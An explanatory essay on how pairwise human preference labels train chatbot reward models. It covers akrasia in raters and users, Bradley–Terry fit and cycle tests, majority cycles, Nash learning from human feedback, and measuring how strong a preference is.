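Holton originally claimed that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean only breaking a resolution. Holton and May (2010) tested this claim with surveys in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and withdrew it. Respondents were more likely to speak of weakness when someone acted against their own judgement, and also when someone broke a resolution, but neither was sufficient, and the morality of the act also affected their answers. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is still the more basic failure, and that breaking a resolution,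 as Holton describes it, is a failed attempt to deal with akrasia.

Holton observes that temptation can corrupt a judgement as well as overpower it, so that people do what they think best at the time but wouldn't have thought best in a cooler moment. Suppose the student resolves at eight o'clock to deal with every criticism he receives, but by eleven has decided that the essay is fine and that A is a fair assessment. His pick now agrees with his judgement. A developer who inferred that he thought A better would be right about his judgement at eleven but not the one he held at eight, and the label wouldn't record his earlier resolution.

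According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, argues that people often decide without judging any option best, because they are indifferent, can't compare the options or haven't had time to work out which is best.

Levy argues that most apparent akrasia is a temporary change of judgement. His main evidence is an experiment in which some people did tasks that required self-control and then chose a film to watch several days later. They chose highbrow films less often than people who hadn't done the tasks. Levy reasons that a film several days away can't be very tempting at the moment of choosing, so the tasks must have changed people's judgement about what to watch. His argument relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes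 that researchers have increasingly questioned this theory, so Levy's explanation is plausible but lacks enough evidence.

### Why it matters whose conversation it is

Holton describes experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel in which young children could ring a bell to get one cookie straight away, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting. Temptation tends to be strongest when people are about to get what they are choosing.

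A rater compares responses meant for someone else. The praise in A is for that person's essay, and if she picks B, she won't have to stay up rewriting the last paragraph. Because the choice doesn't affect her, she has little temptation to pick the response she judges worse. Her label is therefore fairly good evidence of her judgement but poor evidence of what she would want for herself.

She may still be tempted to save effort, and can fail to check the footnote on teenagers and sleep even though she believes she ought to. This is akrasia about doing her job, and it produces labels that differ from the judgement she would have reached with more care. If Levy is right, tiredness may also change her judgement, which would make her label on the fortieth pair of the afternoon worse evidence than her label on the first.

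The student faces much more temptation than the rater, because the essay is his, the praise is for him, and B means two more hours of work. Visitors to Arena are more like the student than the rater, since they vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. The same is true of anyone who is asked to choose the better of two replies while using a chatbot. How much this matters depends on the conversation. Few people are tempted by the worse of two ways to repair a spreadsheet formula, but someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may well pick the reply that takes their side, even if they can see that the other is fairer.

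Users' picks are more direct evidence of what people want at that moment than raters' labels are, but a developer has less reason to assume that users also judged their picks to be best.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. In the model, an online platform is in the host's position because it tries to benefit its users but only has data on their engagement, meaning how many posts or videos they consume.

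Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability q. Spending time on an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

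A visit then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self may keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these is a pure loss of W. Adding the parts together gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its items steadily harder to resist without making them any better.

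| Probability that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Average items consumed | Average benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The platform's data show that consumption has doubled, but give no sign that the benefit has vanished. If p rises any further, the reflective self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so consumption drops from 10 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

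Higher engagement can also mean that users benefit more. If p stays at 0 and the platform makes its items interesting for longer, so that q rises to 8/9, users again consume 9 items on average, but the benefit is 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from the average length of a visit which of these has happened. Appealing to impulse can also help users, up to a point. If items that are harder to resist are also more valuable, so that v is 2 + p, the benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls. Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when no impulsive self is involved, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

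Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to users who choose their next item from several, which makes the choice similar to a pairwise comparison. The user looks at the options in random order and immediately takes any that appeals to the impulsive self. If none does, the reflective self takes the most valuable one or leaves. Suppose many students choose between responses A and B in this way. A tempts them 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, but on reflection they would all choose B. Those who see A first pick it 60% of the time. Those who see B first pick A 54% of the time, because they consider A only if B doesn't tempt them. Overall, students pick A in 57% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these labels would score A about 0.28 higher than B, even though every student thinks B is better.

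These invented numbers show only that such a result is possible. We would need data to learn how often users really pick replies that are bad for them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look for evidence in surveys and in decisions the reflective self is more likely to control, such as whether to visit at all or whether to turn on reminders to take a break. If visits get longer while fewer people visit, the platform is probably serving content that people find hard to resist but don't value on reflection. But the model leaves out habit, and someone who opens an app out of habit hasn't made a reflective decision to visit.

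### Which self counts

In the model, "benefit" means benefit to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the actual ones. When p is 0.8, the user consumes four extra items on average, and these count as a pure loss only because the model gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment.

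The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives a reason to doubt that the reflective self is always right. In her example, Emily has long believed that she should finish her PhD in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but whenever she thinks it over, she dismisses these feelings and concludes that she should carry on. In fact she isn't suited to chemistry. If she quits one day on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what most of her own beliefs and desires support. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. His feelings are a better guide than his judgement, because his judgement rests on what he takes to be a slave owner's property rights and ignores his affection for Jim.

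Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. They may be right, but a flaw in how she reached her decision doesn't show that the judgement she ignored was correct, or that it expressed what she cared about. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson wrote influential accounts of what makes an attitude truly a person's own. Reaching an attitude by reflection may not be enough. The student might have picked up his belief that he should always choose the harshest criticism from a demanding father, and might be better off without it.

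What looks like akrasia can also be doubt that a promised reward will come. Scientific American's *To Predict Success in Children, Look Beyond Willpower* describes an experiment by the psychologist Celeste Kidd, in which an adult promised children better art supplies and either brought them or came back with an excuse. The children then had to wait to get an extra marshmallow. Those whose adult had kept the promise waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three. The second group may have given up sooner because they doubted that the marshmallow was coming, though someone who watched only them might have thought they lacked willpower.

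The student may have similar reasons. He might have picked A out of ignorance, not realising that his essay has no evidence for its central claim. He might expect to be too tired to make good use of B. Or he might have changed his mind and decided that one essay isn't worth a night's sleep. Under Levy's test, weakness is brief and people usually regret it once they recover, whereas a real change of mind lasts. The test is useful, but regret can have other causes. If the student is sorry only after he gets a bad grade, he may have learned that the essay was worse than he thought.

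Asking the student at the time would help, provided he is honest with himself. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that it is usually better to give in while admitting that you are doing wrong than to persuade yourself that you were right all along. The admission also helps the developer, because a student who says "I know B is better, but give me A" reveals both his judgement and his choice. If he has persuaded himself that A is better, he will choose A and sincerely say that it is better.

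## When comparisons can be represented by one number

A developer has to turn people's comparisons between pairs of responses into one score per response. Some sets of comparisons make this impossible, even when everyone sincerely reports which response they judge better.

### What a ranking needs

A user asks a chatbot for a toast to give at his sister's wedding, and it writes three. A is funny, B is moving, and C is short and plain. Scores can match one person's opinion of the toasts if that opinion is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two toasts, the person ranks one above the other or both as equal. It is transitive if a person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

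For a finite list of options, these two conditions guarantee that suitable scores exist. One method gives each toast one point for every toast ranked below it. If someone likes A best and C least, A gets 2 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0. Scores of 900, 5 and 4 would work just as well, because only their order matters. No scores work for someone who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Scores also can't represent someone who neither ranks A and B nor considers them equal, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

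The Bradley–Terry model predicts the size of each majority as well as its direction, so a consistent ranking is not enough for the model to fit. Suppose 70% of people pick A over B, and 70% pick B over C. Each majority implies a score gap of about 0.85, so A scores about 1.69 above C, and the model predicts that 84.5% of people will pick A over C. If only 60% do, the majorities are still transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three percentages.

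Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's bell curve wouldn't help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that both versions imply strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two majorities. Here, A would have to beat C at least 70% of the time.

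Training produces scores anyway. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. These scores predict that 60% of people will pick A over B, 60% will pick B over C, and 70% will pick A over C. The true figures were 70%, 70% and 60%, respectively.

### The cycle test

The gaps between scores have to cancel out around any closed loop of comparisons, just as a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. In the Bradley–Terry model each gap equals the log odds of a comparison, so

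log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If chains of comparisons link all the responses and no comparison is unanimous, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, however long. If C's score is set to 0, the score of any other response is the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons from that response to C. Every such chain gives the same score because the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

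| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log odds around the cycle | Scores that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | Bradley–Terry scores |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 1.29 | Only scores that match the order |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 | None, because the majorities form a circle |

The test works only if the data contain cycles, which are chains of comparisons that lead back to their starting point. Many preference datasets have just two responses to each prompt, so there is no cycle to check within a prompt. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) studies comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. Singh and Davidov prove that without cycles, additive scores fit the average margins perfectly, whatever those margins are. They write that researchers nearly always assume additive scores and have lacked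 formal ways to check them. In NBA results, they found margins around some cycles that no set of team ratings could explain.

### A score without a utility

Economists usually explain scores of this kind by supposing that each option has some utility for the person choosing, and that a little noise affects each choice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Each record consists of a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when one can attach a positive number h to each response so that, for every pair people compared,

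(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is the logarithm of h. This is the cycle test in another form, because ratios like these always multiply to 1 around a cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a process that is certain to produce such data. Imagine one box of winning toasts and another of losing toasts. To make a record, someone draws a toast from each box, without letting one draw influence the other, and ignores any draw that gives the same toast twice. The resulting comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the score

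r(A) = log(A's share of the winning box / A's share of the losing box)

Suppose the winning box contains 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the losing box contains 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. A's score is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, B's is 0 and C's is −0.92. A beats B in 15% of all draws, and B beats A in 6%. A therefore wins about 71% of its comparisons with B, as expected from a score gap of 0.92.

A developer could fill the boxes with the output of a good text generator and a bad one, and the scores would fit perfectly even though nobody in the example wants or values anything. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse: for any comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of boxes would give the same percentages. The real records need not have arisen that way, so one usually can't find a response's score just by dividing its wins by its losses.

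In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) offer a similar reading with one distribution instead of two. They assume that a rater picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p is the rater's "implicit preference distribution". Training a reward model on these choices then recovers the logarithm of p, up to a constant. To test this, they generated 32,768 comparisons from a known distribution with two peaks and trained a small neural network on them. The network's rewards reproduced both peaks.

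One can observe p in a rater's behaviour, using a method that Dumoulin and colleagues credit to earlier work in psychology. The rater picks one of two toasts, then chooses between that toast and another drawn at random, and so on. After thousands of rounds, the share of rounds in which the rater picked each toast equals its probability under p. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the rater will have picked A about 2.7 times as often.

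On this reading, a score describes how often a response wins comparisons, and a response can win for many reasons. If 70 raters always pick A over B and 30 always pick B, A scores 0.85 higher, but 0.85 doesn't measure any rater's attitude. A utility in each rater's head could explain why the scores fit the comparisons well, but the good fit isn't evidence that the utility exists.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no Bradley–Terry scores match the data, training finds the closest set. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities, and gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect. In the example with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60%, equal numbers of comparisons put A's score 0.83 above C's. If the developer collected ten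 times as many comparisons between A and C as for each of the other pairs, with the same majorities, the gap would shrink to about 0.47. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions about how raters behave can produce badly tuned chatbots, and suggest that this may happen, for example, when raters have diverse viewpoints.

### Neither better nor equal

Many philosophers doubt that people's preferences are complete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of his student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his mother. The student found neither option better, but they didn't seem equal either.

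Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equally good ones. Suppose a rater prefers neither a funny toast, A, nor a moving one, B. Someone cuts a weak joke from A, and the rater prefers the new version, A+, to the old one. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. If the rater still has no preference between A+ and B, A and B are incommensurable. No scores can represent these preferences, because A and A+ would both have to score the same as B, but A+ would also have to score higher than A.

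The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can still be compared, and that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In her best-known argument, she compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart was clearly more creative than some talentless sculptor, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. It seems unlikely that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. But neither seems more creative than the other. They don't seem equal either, because making Mozart slightly more creative wouldn't make him more creative than Michelangelo.

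Chang's critics suspect that a series of small improvements can lead to cases where "more creative" is too vague to apply. Others, called epistemicists, think there is always a right answer but we sometimes can't find it. Wang rejects epistemicism, arguing that Sartre's student would still face a hard choice if he could predict exactly what would follow from each option. An epistemicist can reply that the student would still not know how much each consequence mattered. This dispute makes little difference for a reward model, because its scores will rank two toasts even if the rater has no ranking of them.

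A forced choice doesn't show whether the person already had a preference. Wang imagines choosing a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. Wang might prefer Lisbon, might find the cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, or might find the choice hard at first and then come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Wang concludes that preference data can't reveal what people value in hard choices, because people facing them have no preference to reveal.

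This is a little too pessimistic, because the right comparisons could reveal that something was wrong. Suppose raters pick at random when they have no preference. A and B would then split the votes evenly, as would A+ and B, but A+ might beat A 95% of the time. The log odds around that cycle sum to 2.9, so the comparisons fail the cycle test. But the failure doesn't show the cause, since raters might just find it easier to spot an improvement when two toasts are otherwise identical. Developers would also have to collect comparisons of this kind on purpose.

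Another remedy would be a button for pairs that a rater can't compare, like the one in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" button would work, because most people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and the few experts who can wouldn't represent the public. The button might still be worth having, since it would at least keep arbitrary picks out of the labels. Wang suggests training several reward models that weigh qualities such as humour and warmth slightly differently, though this is untested. If all the models score the same toast higher, the system treats it as better. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Cutting one weak joke from a toast wouldn't usually make all the scores agree, so the choice would stay hard, as the small-improvement test describes.

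Two options can be comparable even if the values behind them have no common unit. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post about Chang's work, gives the example of a user asking a chatbot how to build a bomb. The post assumes that helpfulness and harmfulness have no exchange rate, but refusing is plainly better for humanity. The post therefore advises developers to ask raters one overall question, such as which response benefits humanity more, instead of combining separate scores for each value. Coyne recommended nearly the opposite. An overall question works well for the bomb request, but in close cases the rater still has to make the same difficult trade-off, and the label doesn't show how they made it.

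### When majorities form a circle

A group can fail to have a ranking even if everyone in it has one. Suppose three raters rank the toasts as follows:

- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Cleo: C, then A, then B

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described the paradox in the eighteenth century. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) apply the cycle test to this paradox in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each majority has log odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three toasts the same score, as if the raters had no preferences.

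*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers, which is a weaker condition than Bradley and Terry's. The paper proves that, if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They exist for the example with 70%, 70% and 60%, but not for Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose majority preferences form a cycle.

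Liu and colleagues also ask how often cycles should occur. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and in a simulation, about 6% of the possible divisions of a population among these rankings produced a cycle. They prove that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely or some responses moderately favoured.

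Real raters often agree because they notice the same mistakes, so cycles are rarer than they would be if rankings were random. The theorem also counts a single cycle anywhere, even one among three terrible toasts that no chatbot would give. It is good evidence that perfect scores are unlikely to exist for a large set of responses, but we can learn little from it about how much a developer loses by using imperfect ones.

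Dong and colleagues add that a reward model may not detect a cycle if it doesn't distinguish between the responses. A crude model that treats B and C as the same toast loses information, but it also has fewer conflicting majorities to fit. As the model makes finer distinctions, it loses less information but encounters more cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

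Training can pass over a group's favourite even when majority preferences aren't circular. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward modelling follows the Borda count, which ranks options by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but one could defend it, since nobody puts red last and two people put blue last.

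Reward models can ignore a majority's favourite, but Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF still works so well because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that, with one label for every pair, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. They call this success "largely incidental" because developers collect single labels to save money. Developers who collect several labels per pair can get the same result by replacing each pair's labels with the majority label before training.

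The proof is sound, but each label records one person's choice, not the majority's. Suppose that, for each pair of colours, a developer asks one of the five people at random. Blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. Training follows these labels even though they often disagree with the majority. Xiao and colleagues therefore explain why training follows the labels it gets, but that is only part of why RLHF works. Another part may be that people's choices mostly follow a common order.

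### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing used 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, to test how closely people's choices follow a common order. Xing left out ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes between them. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 chatbots.

Xing split the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size. Some of this would arise by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. In the simulations, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The test therefore rejects the Bradley–Terry model for these chatbots.

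However, the scores come very close. The best set loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. Predicting a 50% chance when the true chance is 53% loses roughly the same amount. Some of the loss is noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits.

The rejection depends somewhat on how one handles the votes. It holds if the analysis requires at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each chatbot raises p to 0.06, and also including pairs with fewer votes makes the result no longer significant. The votes don't establish that any particular three chatbots beat one another in a circle. Xing also had to use the pairs that the site had chosen to show people.

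The most important caveat is that these scores are for whole chatbots. Each pair's votes come from many people and prompts, and averaging them can create cycles even if every individual vote follows Bradley–Terry scores for the responses shown. Xing's preferred explanation is that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than others, but the test can't distinguish this from averaging. The test does suggest that a developer could predict the next vote nearly as well from one number per chatbot as from all the previous votes. It can't show this for individual responses, because few of them get enough votes.

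AI judges may not be any more consistent than people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that language models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than noise would explain, for every combination of model and dataset it tested (p < 0.01).

### Models that drop the scalar

Some researchers avoid the problem by not assigning scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, developers train a preference model that takes in a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one over the other. The model can represent a case where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that if developers restrict such a model to the difference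 between two scores, they get the Bradley–Terry model.

Without scores to maximise, training needs a different goal. Two chatbots can play a game in which each is trained to write responses that the preference model favours over the other's. They reach a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A chatbot at equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against any rival. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it should give each toast a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained with one of the original versions of this method beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons on summarising text.

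Liu and colleagues recommend the method because it can preserve minority preferences. They prove that, leaving aside ties and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chatbot varies its responses exactly when no response beats all the others. This happens only when majority preferences form a cycle, so a minority benefits only in that case. If one toast beats every rival by 51% to 49%, the chatbot gives only that toast, even though 49% preferred the rival in each comparison.

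The General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, responses are points on a circle, and each beats those less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced toasts form a perfect cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a model of this kind can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. They therefore combine an ordinary score with a cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, this improved the result by 1.23% with a small Google model, Gemma-2B-it. Gains should be small if cycles make up as little of people's choices as they do of the Arena votes.

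Larger gains can have causes other than learning from cycles. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical version of a related method, Direct Nash Optimization. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Working out how often each response would beat the others takes a lot of computation, so the practical version has GPT-4o rate each response separately and trains the chatbot on pairs whose ratings are far apart. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore loses the original theory's guarantees. It also goes back to using a single number per response, so its gains can't come from learning from cycles.

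## Whether comparisons show how strong a preference is

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler. Response A gives a safe dose and response B gives a dangerous one. Another parent asks for a thank-you note to a teacher, and the two responses are identical except that B misspells "grateful". Nearly every rater picks A both times, and the two labels look the same, even though the first choice might save a child's life and the second only avoids mild embarrassment.

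A single label is ordinal: it shows which response ranks higher but not by how much. Reward scores look cardinal, as if they also measured the size of the difference, because the Bradley–Terry model converts the share of people who pick A into a numerical gap. If 99% of raters pick A in each of two pairs, both gaps are about 4.6, even if the improvement matters much more in one pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar pair of cases to argue that how often people choose a response can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters.

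The model uses Thurstone's assumption that two differences are equally large if people get them wrong equally often. This can work when people waver because they like two options almost equally. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea will sometimes choose coffee, but someone who hates coffee won't. Raters agree about the thank-you note, however, because the misspelling is easy to see and nobody thinks it improves the note, so their agreement shows little about how much they care.

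A developer who could give every user the best possible response would only need to know the order of the responses. In practice, training improves some responses and makes others worse, and the developer tries to raise the average reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why scores that only rank outcomes can't support averages. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes that score 2 and 4, and another an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves all four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average.

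### Measuring strength with gambles

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get cardinal scores from choices between gambles, an idea Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. In the encyclopedia's example, you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. If you would swap a guaranteed trip to Bangkok for a lottery whose prize is a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam only when the chance of Cardiff is at least 75%, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok scores 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

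This method and the Bradley–Terry model both turn probabilities into gaps, but a Bradley–Terry gap depends on how often people pick an option, whereas a von Neumann–Morgenstern gap depends on how much risk a person would accept. Gambles therefore easily show that the preference about the toddler's dose is stronger than the one about the thank-you note. Most parents would accept a misspelt note to avoid even a one in 1,000 chance of getting the dangerous dose. For those parents, the gap between the doses is more than 1,000 times the gap between the notes.

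The method works only for people whose preferences are complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Independence says that a choice between two lotteries shouldn't depend on a prize they have in common. The economist Maurice Allais found that people often violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in whether both options include an extra 66% chance of $2,400, so no set of utilities fits both preferences.

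Some economists also doubted that these utilities measure strength of preference at all. You might insist on a 75% chance of Cardiff because you dislike gambling, not because Bangkok is nearly as good. The economist John Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002) that Leonard Savage warned against confusing the new utilities with the older notion of utility without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The encyclopedia, however, treats the method as a way to measure how strongly a rational person prefers one certain option to another.

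The dispute matters less for choosing between chatbots, because a chatbot is a kind of gamble. Nobody knows which prompt will come next, and the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. Whitfill and Slocum show that the same mathematics applies. If a developer's preferences between chatbots meet the four conditions, individual responses can be given scores such that the developer always prefers the chatbot with the higher expected total. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change which chatbot has the higher total. The scores can also be multiplied by a positive number, but it must be the same number for every prompt. A gap of 4.6 on the dose must therefore mean the same amount of improvement as a gap of 4.6 on the note.

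### Identical labels, different best chatbots

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two chatbots answering three prompts. The first chatbot avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, and the second gives slightly better answers to the other two, so the second wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the first chatbot is better by 99.6 overall.

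No training method that uses only ordinal labels, which record which response is better but not by how much, can always find the best available chatbot. The proof needs just two chatbots that differ on two prompts, each of them better on one. Two developers might agree about which response is better for every prompt, while one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would prefer different chatbots but produce the same labels. A method that uses only those labels has to pick the same chatbot for both developers, so one of them doesn't get the chatbot they prefer. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

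The theorem shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how often. If one chatbot could give the best response to both prompts, there would be no trade-off to get wrong. To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began. This suggests that training often makes some responses worse while improving others, though some of those losses may have risen because of overfitting or mistaken labels.

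The theorem also assumes that a label always records the better response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if a person's choices instead vary as the Bradley–Terry model describes, enough repeated comparisons would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. The theorem alone is therefore no objection to the model. The stronger objection is that people's choices don't seem to vary in this way, as in the examples of the dose and the note. Developers also rarely repeat a comparison with the same person, so they can't observe how often that person's choice would change.

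Even if everyone did follow the model, pooling different people's choices would lose information about strength. Suppose 30% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. If users pick their favourite 99.3% of the time when the gap is 1 and 73% of the time when it is 0.2, A wins 48.6% of the comparisons. A reward model therefore scores B slightly higher, although A's average value is 0.30 and B's is 0.14. The minority's strong preference counts for too little because the probability of picking A can't exceed 100%, however much a user prefers it. If each user makes one comparison, the labels are indistinguishable from those of a population in which everyone very slightly prefers B.

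Gölz and colleagues prove that this problem affects every training method. With the amount of noise in this example and one comparison per user, any method will sometimes choose an option when the best one has about 2.5 times its average utility. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, and RLHF does worse. These results assume that one user's utility of 0.2 means the same as another's. People's choices can't establish this, even when they choose between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, two people could both rate Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, although one thinks the cities range from a living hell to a dream come true and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad.

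### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure how strong preferences are, Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of rating chatbots. The raters picked the better of two responses and stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. Some raters, instead of stating a sum of money, compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The raters made more than 25,000 judgements, and reported that stating an amount made each comparison take only about 6–10% longer.

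Money is a useful measure because $5 is five times $1, whereas five stars needn't be five times as good as one. The team trains a model so that the gap between two scores matches the stated amount. They prove that with enough data this always finds the best available chatbot, if the amounts are accurate and an extra dollar is always worth the same.

The amounts look sensible in the two examples given. One prompt asked for some common data structures, and the rejected response was only a spreadsheet error message. The rater valued the better response at 6.34. Another prompt asked what people mean by "nuclear family", and both responses answered it, but one was more formal and informative. The rater valued that improvement at 0.13.

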